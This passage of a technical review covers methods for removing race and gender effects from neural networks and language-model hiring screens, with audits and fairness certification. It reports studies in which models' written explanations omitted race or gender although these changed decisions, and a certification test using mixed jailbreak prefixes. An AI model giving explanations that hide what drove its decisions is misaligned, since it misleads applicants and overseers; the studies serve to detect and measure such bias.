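and it outputs "true" when their sum is more than 1. It gives the right answer for all four inputs. The causal model has one variable for each input, aligned with h₁ and h₂. Now take h₁ from the input (true, false), where it is 0.45, and h₂ from (false, true), where it is 0.5. Both variables are true, so the causal model outputs "true", but the activations add up to only 0.95 and the network outputs "false".

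The swap fails because each activation contains a little of the other input, and the network needs those extra amounts to reach its threshold. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail this way, so the network matches the causal model on 81.25% of them. A single training update strengthened the main weights and lowered the threshold, which raised the match rate to 100% without changing any of the network's ordinary answers.

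On larger tasks, the method sometimes helped networks handle new kinds of input. In one task, a picture contains four handwritten digits, and the first digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The test used combinations that were missing from the training data. Ordinary training scored 0%, and interchange training scored 93.9%. But ordinary training with extra pictures, made by swapping digits between existing pictures, scored 90.9%, so most of the gain did not require changing the activations.

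The difference between behaviour and structure was clearer in a task about logical relations between sentences. Training on extra examples produced perfect answers but low agreement with the causal model under swaps, whereas interchange training achieved nearly 100% on both. A network can therefore answer correctly without having the internal structure its designers intended.

### Writing a forbidden path as absent

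The construction below uses the screening example to show how one might apply Geiger and colleagues' method to forbidden factors, which they did not do themselves.

Suppose applicants send in CVs, which may contain signs of their neighbourhood in many places. The causal model has one variable for the test score and one for the neighbourhood, and it computes the decision from the test score alone. We align each variable with its own block of activations and train the network on two kinds of swap. If we swap in another applicant's test block, the network should output that applicant's test score, and if we swap in another applicant's neighbourhood block, the output should stay the same.

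A network could easily satisfy the second requirement by accident, by leaving the neighbourhood block empty and storing Q − N in the test block. It would then fail the first requirement, because the output after the swap would be one point too low if the source applicant lives in neighbourhood 1. Forbidding only one of two paths out of the same variable, as in the college example, would require path patches. Training would change educational opportunity only where it feeds directly into the test score, and require the decision to stay the same.

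Someone would still have to supply the right output for every swap. If the only available labels are past decisions that penalised neighbourhood 1, the engineers need an equation for what those decisions would have been without the penalty. Training can then impose their causal model on the network, but it can't show whether that model is correct.

### Patching and steering a model of tabular data

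In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) combine generated counterfactuals with patching and steering. Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations while it runs. They tested TabPFN v2, a transformer for tabular data, on two tasks with race as the forbidden factor: predicting urinary tract infections in young children (the UTICalc data) and predicting whether defendants in Florida would reoffend within two years (the COMPAS data).

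The researchers created counterfactual pairs in two ways. The first changed only the recorded race. For the second, they asked Llama 3 8B, a small language model, what else in the record would have been different if the person's race had been different. They then switched off each of TabPFN's 12 layers in turn to see how much of race's effect disappeared. The steering vector was the difference between the most influential layer's activations for the two versions of a record.

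The table shows how steering changed the average effect of race on the predicted probability.

| Source of the steering vector | Tested on UTICalc | Tested on COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| UTICalc, race flipped | −0.154 | −0.089 |
| COMPAS, race flipped | −0.125 | +0.165 |
| UTICalc, language model | −0.021 | −0.018 |
| COMPAS, language model | −0.088 | −0.046 |

The effect fell in seven of the eight cases. The vector that reduced the effect most also lowered accuracy by 5.5 percentage points on UTICalc and 4.3 on COMPAS. Vectors based on the language model's counterfactuals lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. In the eighth case, steering with a vector learned from COMPAS made race matter more on COMPAS itself. Anderson and colleagues suspect this happened because flipping race did not change other features highly correlated with it.

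Vectors learned on one task usually worked on the other, and Anderson and colleagues suggest that the model may represent race the same way in both. The evidence for this is weak. Switching off the most influential layer removed only 1.6% of race's effect, so patching had not found a place where the model mainly processes race. Anderson and colleagues also don't report testing random vectors of the same size. Without that comparison, the learned vectors might be reducing the effect simply by making all predictions less responsive.

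Most of the reduction was in the direct effect, which the paper interprets as the influence of race itself rather than of features correlated with race. Its definitions don't support this reading. The mediator in its calculations is a layer's activations, so the direct effect is only the influence that bypasses those activations.

Anderson and colleagues say the framework needs no prior causal model, but the eight-billion-parameter language model in effect supplies one. For COMPAS, for example, it had to estimate how many earlier offences a defendant's record would show if the defendant had been of another race. The instructions were to change only what race could plausibly cause and to avoid stereotypes, which left the hardest judgements to the model.

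The researchers checked its answers against a causal graph that an algorithm had estimated from the same data. They discarded the 32% of UTICalc pairs and 23% of COMPAS pairs that conflicted with the graph. The algorithm assumes linear relationships and no hidden common causes. Anderson and colleagues accept that the results are approximations that depend on the assumed causes, and say that their method does not certify a model as fair.

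### What a patch can get wrong

Networks often store several features in the same activations. Patching a whole layer to change the network's representation of race may therefore change other features too, a side effect that Anderson and colleagues accepted. Distributed alignment search is meant to be more precise. It learns a rotation of the activations that lines up a variable spread over many of them with a few of the new dimensions, then swaps only the values along those dimensions.

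Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied a version of this method to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters, which had to say whether a price fell within a given range. They compared four possible algorithms, two of which check the price against the ends of the range. Those two matched the model's behaviour under swaps at least 85% of the time, which is how often the model solved the task. The other two, one of which uses the distance from the middle of the range, peaked at about 72%, compared with about 60% for a random rotation. The search can therefore be used to reject explanations as well as support them.

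Language models can compensate through backup pathways when researchers remove a component, so a component may normally carry information about race even if removing it doesn't change the decision. Race may also still influence the decision through another path after engineers block one, so they need to measure the total effect again after each repair.

A patch can also put the network in a state that no real input produces, as in the "x₁ and x₂" example, where none of the four inputs gives activations of 0.45 and 0.5 together. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found such states across a wide range of patching methods. They are harmless if later layers ignore how they differ from normal states, but they can also activate pathways that are dormant in normal use, so that the output changes as the researchers predicted but for the wrong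 reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeeded for the right reason, so a method that claims to identify them can't be checked against known answers.

### Whether any algorithm fits any network

Alignment search becomes less informative as the mapping between network and causal model becomes more flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the mapping can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The theorem assumes a countable set of possible inputs and a network large enough to fit the algorithm's structure. It also assumes that every layer preserves all the information about the input and can lead to every possible output.

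The researchers then tried flexible mappings on networks that break the assumption that the network solves the task. After text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". They aligned a simple algorithm for this task with language models whose weights were still random. Agreement under swaps reached 100% even though the models had learned nothing, so the mapping itself had evidently learned the task.

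*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) replies that the theorem is acceptable for a minimal notion of implementing an algorithm. A good explanation should also predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further training, which contrived mappings are unlikely to do. An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply, because agreement was low when the test sentences used names absent from the mapping's training data. Auditors could therefore fit an alignment on one set of applicants and test it on a clearly different set.

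Restricting the mapping to linear functions avoids the theorem but can still produce false results. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) invented a grammatical rule that no English speaker follows, in which "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". They still found a linear alignment with Pythia-1B, a small language model, under which swapping the subject's gender strongly affected the verb. One direction in the activations distinguishes men from women, and another controls whether the verb is singular or plural. The alignment connects these two directions, although there is no reason for the model to connect them.

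The same thing could happen in an audit of a hiring model. If one direction separates applicants by race and another controls acceptance, a search might connect them and make race appear to determine the decision. A successful swap proves only that race can be made to control the output through that alignment. In the language model's real rule for singular and plural subjects, the direction that separated the inputs also controlled the verb, while in the false rule the two directions were at right angles. Checking this angle, or comparing unpatched runs on two versions of an application, could help auditors spot false alarms.

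Removing a supposed feature is another way to check whether the model uses it. In Llama 3.1 8B, Sutter and colleagues found two dimensions that seemed to record whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers. Deleting them lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model probably didn't rely on them, although a backup pathway could also explain the small drop.

Researchers had already disagreed about how much such findings matter. Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can work by combining a direction the network ignores with one that is normally dormant, and they regarded the resulting explanations as illusions. Several developers of alignment search replied that a real feature can partly overlap with directions that later layers ignore, so using those directions doesn't make an explanation false. Sutter and colleagues argue that the more basic fault is connecting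 two directions that are unrelated in the model's computation.

These objections apply mainly to searching for a causal model in an already trained network. In interchange intervention training, engineers choose which activations represent each variable before training starts, then train the network to match that choice. Low loss can't be the result of a flexible mapping, so it is better evidence that the network has the intended structure. Engineers would lose this advantage if they trained a flexible mapping together with the network.

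Even with a fixed alignment, the result covers only the inputs and swaps that the engineers tested. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) shows that an agreement score is an average over a chosen distribution of inputs and swaps. A network can score differently when each variable is swapped with a probability of 0.5 rather than 0.1, because the test is much more severe. In the construction above, a high average could also hide failures for an uncommon kind of applicant, such as the group 0 members who live in neighbourhood 1.

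## Tests on language models that screen applicants

Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested an internal edit to language models on hiring decisions in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They took up to 120 real CVs from people in information technology, added names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White man or woman, and asked the models whether to interview each applicant. The rest of each CV stayed the same, so the test doesn't measure how race or gender had already affected the applicant's career.

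Each prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias:

- a one-line reminder that discrimination is illegal
- a longer warning against discriminating either for or against historically disadvantaged groups
- a request to check for hidden assumptions and unnecessary job requirements
- a three-paragraph statement of principles, which warns against favouring anyone because of race

These instructions seemed to be enough when the prompts were short. The average gap in interview rates between Black and White applicants was less than 2 percentage points in each of the four open models tested (models whose weights anyone can download).

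### Adding realistic details

Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include. They named a company, such as Meta or General Motors, and pasted in a description of its culture from its careers page. Some prompts also asked the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Averaged over the four instructions, the gaps reached up to 12 points and always favoured Black and female applicants. Some single combinations of model, context and instruction reached 15 points. With Meta's description and a yes-or-no answer, three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points. Asking for written reasoning first reduced the gaps, although GPT-4o's was still 3.8 points. Adding the demand for top candidates increased them again.

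The gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted every mention of diversity from Meta's page, even though such mentions might have prompted the models to favour some groups. An employer who tested only a short prompt would not have seen the gaps.

### Explanations that leave out race and gender

The researchers searched the commercial models' explanations of their decisions for keywords and had GPT-4o review them. They found no mention of race or gender, even where the decisions showed a clear gap.

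They also tested Claude 4 Sonnet, which was trained to reason before answering. With a slightly less selective prompt, its interview rates were 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black applicants than for White ones, and for women than for men. For 63 CVs, changing the applicant's race or gender changed the decision, and none of the reasoning in those cases acknowledged either factor. One CV described a long military career in IT. When the applicant was named Tamika Williams, the model described the skills as transferable and recommended an interview. When the name was Todd Baker, it cited the lack of experience at modern technology companies and recommended rejection. Each explanation is plausible alone, so a reader would notice the bias only by comparing the two.

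Models sometimes cite the forbidden factor in their explanations. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on CVs from the same dataset. It called a bias unstated if the model cited the factor in at most 30% of the cases where it changed the decision. In one test that varied the racial association of names, four models had unstated gaps of 3.0 to 3.5 points in favour of Black-associated names. In another test of race, six of the seven models cited race too often for the bias to count as unstated. A model's explanation can therefore reveal that race affected a decision, but an explanation that leaves out race is not evidence that it had no effect.

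### How the edit works

The method, called affine concept editing, changes the activations while the model runs. For race, it takes four steps at each layer:

1. **Find the group averages.** Run the model on made-up decisions, such as hiring and lending cases, in which the person is either Black or White. Average the activations over all token positions for each group, giving vectors r₁ and r₀.
2. **Find a direction.** Subtract one average from the other, then divide each coordinate of the result by that activation's standard deviation. Rescale the resulting vector to length 1 and call it u.
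3. **Find the midpoint.** Calculate how far each group's average lies along u, and take the value halfway between: b = ½(r₁·u + r₀·u).
4. **Edit.** When the model reads a CV, replace every activation vector v with v − (v·u − b)u.

The same steps give a direction for gender, and the model subtracts both corrections at every layer and every token. If the groups' averages lie at 1 and 3 along the race direction, the race correction moves every activation to the midpoint, 2, along that direction.

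In early trials, the researchers set this value to zero instead of the midpoint. That worked for two of the models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, possibly because their activations are unusually large. Dividing by the standard deviation also reduced the damage to these models' general abilities.

The edit resembles LEACE but lacks its guarantee that no linear predictor can recover the group, so the evidence for it has to come from the experiments. Suppose the group averages differ by (1, 1) and the two activations have standard deviations of 1 and 2. The direction u is then proportional to (1, 0.5). Removing it leaves the averages differing by (−0.2, 0.4), so a linear predictor could still partly separate the groups.

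### What remained after the edit

The table shows each model's interview rate for Black applicants minus its rate for White applicants, in percentage points, before and after the edit, averaged over the four instructions. A negative number means the model favoured White applicants. In the last column, a college affiliation rather than a name suggests the applicant's race.

| Model | Meta | General Motors, top 10% only | Meta, college affiliation |
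|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 5.3 → 0.5 | 2.3 → 0.3 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 5.3 → −0.6 | 7.6 → −2.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.5 → 0.0 | 2.6 → 1.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 5.7 → 0.2 | 7.6 → −1.0 |

Gender gaps shrank too. The largest average gap left in any test was 2.4 points in favour of women, down from 6.8, for Mistral with Meta's description. Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining gaps were typically under 1% and always below 2.5%.

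Those limits apply to averages across instructions, in which opposite gaps cancel. For Gemma-3 12B with Meta's description, the edited model favoured Black applicants by 1.4, 1.8 and 0.5 points under three instructions and White applicants by 2.7 points under the fourth, which averages to 0.2. An employer would use only one instruction, and the largest gaps under a single instruction were 4.5 points for race, in the college test, and 5.4 points for gender, both in Gemma-3 12B. Some of this may be noise, since 4.5 points is only ten decisions out of 222. The results also don't show how many individual decisions still changed with the name after the edit.

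Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general ability across many subjects, fell by 0.10 points for Mistral, 0.48 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.11 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.71 for Gemma-3 12B.

The edit also changed how many applicants the models accepted. With short prompts, overall acceptance rates moved by at most 1.8 percentage points. With Meta's description, Gemma-3 12B's rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, and Mistral's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. That fits Mistral, whose acceptance rates went from about 34% for White applicants and 46% for Black applicants to about 33% for both. But Gemma-3 12B's rates rose from 48% and 59% to 67% for both groups, so the edit must have changed more than the effect of race in that model. The CVs weren't labeled with correct decisions, so we can't tell whether the newly accepted applicants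 were better or worse than those the original model would have accepted.

The edit does not change the weights, so users have to apply it every time the model runs. It also requires access to the activations, so an employer who uses a commercial model over the internet can't apply it. Karvonen and Marks did not compare the edit with fine-tuning, which would have stored the change in the weights. Their synthetic data would be poor for training on outputs, because models already treat the groups almost equally in such simple cases. Activation consistency training could still correct differences in the activations, because two prompts can produce different activations and the same answer.

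### Whether a college should count

In the college test, the researchers removed the names and added a line saying the applicant was active in a college's alumni technology network. They used two historically Black colleges, Howard University and Morehouse College, to suggest a Black applicant, and two mainly White ones, Georgetown University and Emory University, to suggest a White applicant. Each pair has one college in Washington and one in Atlanta, and the researchers considered the colleges' academic standing broadly comparable.

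The race direction came from synthetic cases unrelated to these colleges, yet removing it greatly reduced the effect of college in the two models where that effect was largest. Karvonen and Marks accept that a college can also signal prestige or region, but they treat this result as their strongest evidence that the models were inferring race. It is good evidence, but it would be stronger with a control that edits random directions of the same kind, which they don't report. That would show how much of the effect disappears when an edit disturbs the model in some other way.

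If the models did infer race from college, whether they should ignore the college depends on which paths the employer permits. If race must not affect the decision through education, the college is a forbidden proxy and the edit removes an unwanted influence. If education is a permitted path, the employer may want a degree from a particular college to count, even though race affects who attends it. The test avoids the hardest version of this question by using comparable colleges. If one college taught a relevant skill especially well, an edit that removed everything associated with race might also remove some of the credit for that skill.

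### A race subspace that transferred poorly

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, also tried to remove race, with more limited success. They used invented applicants for college places and jobs. Each prompt gave a few qualifications, such as grades or years of experience, and a name that suggested an Asian, Black, Latino or White person. Gemma 2B admitted 62% of White applicants and 50% of Black ones, a gap in the opposite direction from that of the larger models above. Instructions not to discriminate often widened the differences or made the model accept or reject nearly everyone.

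Nguyen and Tan then used distributed alignment search to find a "race subspace" of 500 dimensions, out of 2,048, at the last token of one layer. Swapping two applicants' values in this subspace gave the same decision as swapping their names about 85% of the time. To remove race's influence, they replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with an average over all races.

The researchers measured bias by comparing the model's four decisions for each set of qualifications, one for each race. They took the standard deviation of each set's decisions, averaged these across all sets, and multiplied by 100. The score is 0 if race never changes a decision and 50 if every applicant would be accepted under two races and rejected under the other two. The averaging intervention reduced Gemma's score from 13.54 to 5.75 for admissions and from 8.55 to 5.31 for hiring. Deleting the subspace reduced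 the admissions score further, to 2.60, but made the model reject every job applicant. Because rejecting everyone also gives a score of 0, the researchers tracked acceptance rates too.

The admissions subspace also worked on hiring, where it reduced the score from 7.28 to 2.67. It failed when the admissions profile was written as a bulleted list instead of a sentence, because the acceptance rate fell from 41% to about 4%. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, the subspace did little better than averaging the layer's entire activations. On the other model, Llama 3.2 3B, the method reduced bias by 32% on admissions but failed on hiring, and it transferred even less well than on the first model.

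Several differences could explain why Karvonen and Marks did better. They used larger models and edited every layer and token, while Nguyen and Tan edited one token at one layer. Their direction also came from averages over many kinds of decision, so it probably depended less on the wording of any one prompt. Neither paper shows which of these differences mattered.

The two measures also differ in that Nguyen and Tan's score counts every decision that changes with race, whereas changes in opposite directions cancel out in a gap between acceptance rates. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini would do worse than GPT-3.5-turbo on Nguyen and Tan's score, even though its gap is much smaller. Halving that score may therefore be a greater achievement than it seems when compared with nearly eliminating a gap.

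### Removing neurons and features

Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, removed smaller parts of the network. They looked for individual neurons whose activations changed most when a prompt mentioned, for example, a Muslim instead of a Christian, and zeroed up to 40 of them in models with one to three billion parameters. The smallest Llama model kept 99.49% of its performance on tests of reasoning and knowledge. They measured bias with multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, not with hiring decisions, and it went up in some cases and down in others. They had chosen neurons only by how much the activations changed, so they mixed neurons that pushed towards a stereotype with neurons that pushed against it.

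*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with features, which are patterns of activation that a second network extracts from the model. Removing certain features from Gemma-2-9B reduced stereotypes about race, gender and occupation without harming the model's ability to recognise names. Removing features chosen the same way for education increased bias. The paper concludes that the bias comes from mechanisms specific to each task, which fits Nguyen and Tan's results better than the broad transfer that Karvonen and Marks found.

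A method that works for race may not work for other forbidden factors. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) subtracted a learned direction for irrelevant cues, such as a suggested answer. This corrected only 7% to 20% of the errors the cues caused.

### Equal decisions with race still represented

Gemma-3 12B treated the groups almost equally until Karvonen and Marks added details about the employer. They tried to predict such changes from the activations of several models and found a suggestive link between race- or gender-related features and later bias. But they had few models and many ways to run the analysis, and they drew no firm conclusion.

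Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave the same model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in a racially associated name. Approval rates did not differ by race, but the average difference between the two groups' activations grew through the layers until just before the end. Adding a large multiple of this difference to a middle layer reversed nearly all of the decisions it targeted. The intervention worked mainly when it pushed applications with White-associated names towards the Black average, which turned approvals into denials. In Qwen2.5, the asymmetry was reversed.

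These reversals do not show that race affected the original decisions. The researchers multiplied the average difference by between 5 and 40, which may put the network in states that no real application produces. It is more worrying that they could make the model discriminate so easily. Training fewer than 6,000 parameters in a single layer produced consistent bias, and so did prompts that another language model had refined, even though the prompts did not explicitly ask for biased decisions. A lender who checked only the original model's approval rates would not know how easily they could be changed.

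### How recent models treat applicants

The most extensive recent comparison is the June 2026 audit by Gao and colleagues, who tested fourteen models on 24,024 pairs of applications for entry-level jobs. For thirteen of the models, they also compared 48,048 pairs of male and female names. The table shows which group each model favoured and by how many percentage points.

| Model | Race | Gender |
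|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | White, 2.12 | Men, 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No significant gap | Women, 5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Black, 0.61 | Women, 1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Black, 3.01 | Women, 0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Black, 0.70 | Women, 0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No significant gap | Women, 0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Black, 0.37 | No significant gap |
| GPT-oss-120b | No significant gap | Women, 0.68 |
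| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Black, 1.04 | Women, 2.12 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | Black, 0.40 | Not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Black, 1.04 | Women, 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No significant gap | No significant gap |
| Gemma-4-31B | Black, 0.67 | Women, 0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | Black, 1.60 | Women, 0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, is the oldest of these models and the only one that favoured men. Its race gap was slightly larger than the 1.6-point gap that an earlier field experiment found among large American employers. The race gaps for Gemini and Grok and the gender gap for Gemma could be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested.

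Most of these gaps are much smaller than the ones Karvonen and Marks found, but the prompts were simpler. They gave the company's name, the job title and the location, but didn't describe the company's culture or demand exceptional candidates. They contained no instruction against bias, and the models answered without written reasoning. The audit therefore can't show whether newer models would still treat applicants nearly equally under the conditions that produced the larger gaps.

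In 2,803 pairs, GPT-oss-120b, like GPT-5.4-mini, had no significant race gap but changed many decisions when the name changed. It called back only 13% of applicants, so about 45% of its callbacks went to people it rejected under the other name. In the gender audit, its callback rate was 45%. This difference is unexplained, and it suggests that the model's answers may have been unstable for reasons other than race.

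A model can also apply different standards to groups whose average scores are similar. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash score 172,800 combinations of invented freelancers and projects. Average scores differed very little between demographic groups, but the same evidence of competence counted more for some groups than for others.

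The change of direction since 2023 probably comes from instruction tuning. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, compared ten pairs of models before and after this training, using profiles that stated each applicant's demographic group. The advantages for female and Black applicants grew about fivefold. The models also became several times more responsive to qualifications, which had barely affected their decisions before, so part of the change may reflect a stronger response to everything in the profile.

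Across all the trained models, employers would have selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black applicants 8% more often than White ones. They would have selected disabled applicants 6% less often than otherwise identical applicants without disabilities. Wang and colleagues found a similar split inside Olmo-3-32B, where the training shifted the final layer's representations of race and gender towards hiring and its representation of disability away from it.

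There is no reason to expect an edit that neutralises only race and gender to remove the penalty for disability. Someone would have to identify disability as a factor, find a direction for it and test the edit again. Even for race and gender, nobody appears to have published a repeat of Karvonen and Marks's edit on models released in 2026.

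## What can be certified

Karvonen and Marks reduced the average gaps in interview rates, but an employer or regulator may want a guarantee. That word can refer to at least four different claims:

- The forbidden factor rarely changes the output for inputs like those somebody has tested.
- It never changes the output for any input in a defined set.
- No decision rule that uses a given representation can produce more than a stated gap between groups.
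- It has no influence on the decision through any forbidden path, including its effects on people's lives.

### No change on tested pairs

Suppose a tester draws n counterfactual pairs at random and the model gives the same decision for both versions of every pair. If the failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, which is 0.1% for 3,000 pairs. A single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/n.

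This test works on a model of any size and needs no access to its internals. But it bounds only the average over the distribution that the pairs came from. In the screening example, group 0 members who live in neighbourhood 1 make up 5% of applicants. About 150 of 3,000 random pairs would start from such a person, so the bound for them alone is 3/150, or 2%.

Language models usually choose words partly at random, so they may answer the same prompt differently each time. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that tests based on pairs rest on a tacit assumption that the changed attribute caused every difference. It describes recent methods that rule out chance as an explanation by using the same random numbers for both runs.

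Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, applied this kind of bound to nine language models. They took prompts that differed only in gender or race, put the same random prefix in front of each, and used an automatic detector to judge whether the answers showed bias. From the results for 50 prefixes, they calculated a 95% confidence interval for the probability of unbiased answers. Some prefixes combined instructions from several known jailbreaks and randomly changed a few words. The table gives results for 250 sets of prompts about men and women in various professions, with the certified ranges averaged over the sets.

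| Model | Unbiased, no prefix | Unbiased, one fixed jailbreak | Certified range, random jailbreak mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 41.0% | 22–42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 50.2% | 44–67% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 74.1% | 60–83% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 80–96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 99.8% | 92–100% |

GPT-4 looked almost perfect on the fixed prompts, so a conventional benchmark would not have revealed its weakness. The certificates are fairly weak, because 50 unbiased responses out of 50 give a lower bound of about 93% on the probability of an unbiased response. They also depend on the bias detector, which agreed with human judgements in 76% of cases. Some models passed by refusing to answer. *Lumos* (2025) includes the same kind of test in a more general framework for certifying systems built on language models.

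### No change on any input in a defined set

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, define global individual fairness as

f(x, s₁) = f(x, s₂)

for every combination of other features x and every two values s₁ and s₂ of the forbidden factor. Local versions cover only one person or the region around them. To check the global version, a verifier typically divides the possible inputs into regions and searches each one for a counterexample. It may find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time. Zhang and Sun cite a study by Biswas and Rajan in which a verifier found counterexamples for 19 of 25 classifiers, reached no answer for six and verified none.

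This definition only requires the model to pass the flip test on every input, so an engineer can meet it by withholding the factor from the model. The proof is more useful when the model has to read the factor, or when the definition also allows proxies to change.

Zhang and Sun also prove that if none of the activations that feed the output change with the forbidden factor, for any input, then the decision can't change either. Activation consistency training is meant to provide this guarantee, but it covers only the training pairs.

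Zhang and Sun start with a network that a verifier has proved fair. Their starting networks are easy to verify partly because they are not very useful; one predicted reoffending with only 55.6% accuracy. During training, Zhang and Sun randomly replace some values of the forbidden factor, which is meant to make the updates favour no group on average. Their proof that this training preserves fairness covers one small update and shows only that the updated network is "expected to be" fair. A property that holds on average over random updates may not hold for the network that training produced, so the proof doesn't support their conclusion that the finished network needs no further verification.

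### Certificates for individual people

Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, divide the work between three parties. A regulator defines which people count as similar, for example those who differ only in race and slightly in income. A data producer trains an encoder that gives similar people similar representations. A data consumer trains a classifier on the representations. Certifying the decision for a person x takes two steps:

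1. The producer calculates the largest distance ε between the representation of x and that of anyone similar to x. There may be infinitely many similar people, so an optimisation program finds the exact maximum.
2. The consumer proves that the classifier gives the same answer for every representation within ε of the one for x.

Suppose an encoder turns each applicant in the screening example into the number Q − 0.1N, the employer accepts anyone above zero, and people count as similar if they differ only in neighbourhood. Then ε is 0.1. An applicant whose representation is 0.5 gets a certificate. The method never certifies a decision wrongly, but it can fail to certify a fair one. For example, an applicant with a test score of 0.15 who lives in neighbourhood 1 has a representation of 0.05 and doesn't get a certificate, because some numbers within 0.1 of 0.05 are below zero. Yet the same applicant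 would also be accepted in neighbourhood 0, with a representation of 0.15.

Ruoss and colleagues tested the method on six tabular datasets, mostly with encoders that had one hidden layer of 20 neurons. They certified every person in the test data for four datasets, 99.8% for a fifth and 51.1% for the sixth when similar people could differ only in certain categorical attributes. When numerical attributes could also vary slightly, the share certified ranged from 28.9% to 97.6%. Each new applicant needs a separate certificate, which took about a second or less on average. They also warn that the regulator may build bias into the definition of similarity, and that a model can satisfy the definition by treating everyone equally badly.

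*Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) extended certification to images by using a generative model to define which images show similar people. Its certificates therefore depend on whether the generative model changes the right attributes of a person.

Chaudhary and colleagues say that current verifiers need access to a language model's internals and become too imprecise as models grow. Engineers can still reduce bias without a proof. *COFT* (2026) constrains language models as they generate text. In tests on two models with up to 13 billion parameters, it reduced bias by roughly 20% to 40% compared with the strongest of four alternatives.

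### Designs that keep the factor away from the decision

Computer security has a similar requirement called noninterference, meaning that a program's secret inputs cannot affect its public outputs. *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Teuber and Beckert, 2023) treats the forbidden factor as the secret. Existing security tools can then check whether that factor can affect a program's decisions by tracing where information can flow in its code.

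One of these tools was used to check the German government's program for calculating tax on wages. The program has about 1,500 lines of code and 35 inputs, including a person's religion, which it needs for church tax. Testing every combination of inputs would be impossible because 21 of them can be any whole number. The tool proved automatically that religion doesn't affect the wage tax in any version from 2015 to 2023. The program can therefore read the forbidden factor for one purpose with a guarantee that it doesn't affect another.

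A factor is sometimes allowed to affect a decision in specified cases. For example, a lender might require a higher credit score from applicants close to retirement, to make sure they can afford to repay sooner. Teuber and Beckert show how to declare such an exception and prove that age makes no difference in all other cases. Critics can then dispute the declared exception.

Teuber and Beckert leave machine learning systems for future work, but the reasoning also applies to a neural network's connections. If no chain of connections leads from an input to the decision, that input can't affect the decision, whatever the weights are. Dong and Qin's method of running a network separately on each block of a graph gives this kind of guarantee. This is harder to do for a CV, because signs of race may appear anywhere in the text and a language model combines information from all of it, so deleting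 the name guarantees only that the name has no effect.

### A limit on the gap for every later classifier

A company that shares a representation with customers may have no control over the classifiers they train on it. It can still put an upper bound on how unequal those classifiers' decisions could be if it knows how well the best possible adversary could guess a person's group from the representation.

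Balanced accuracy is the average of the adversary's accuracy on the two groups. Take any decision rule that accepts a larger share of group 1, and use it as an adversary by guessing "group 1" for everyone it accepts and "group 0" for everyone it rejects. Its balanced accuracy is

½[P(reject | A = 0) + P(accept | A = 1)] = ½(1 + gap),

where the gap is the difference in acceptance rates. If the rule favours group 0 instead, we reverse the guesses. No rule can beat the best possible adversary, so

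gap ≤ 2 × (best balanced accuracy) − 1.

If the best balanced accuracy is 0.55, no decision rule can have a gap of more than 0.10.

This bound requires the best possible adversary, which may be stronger than any tested so far. Suppose the strongest of several trained networks reaches 0.55 but a better one could reach 0.70. The true limit on the gap is then 0.40. Elazar and Goldberg showed with their attackers that this problem occurs in practice. Linear guardedness doesn't solve it, because it covers only linear predictors.

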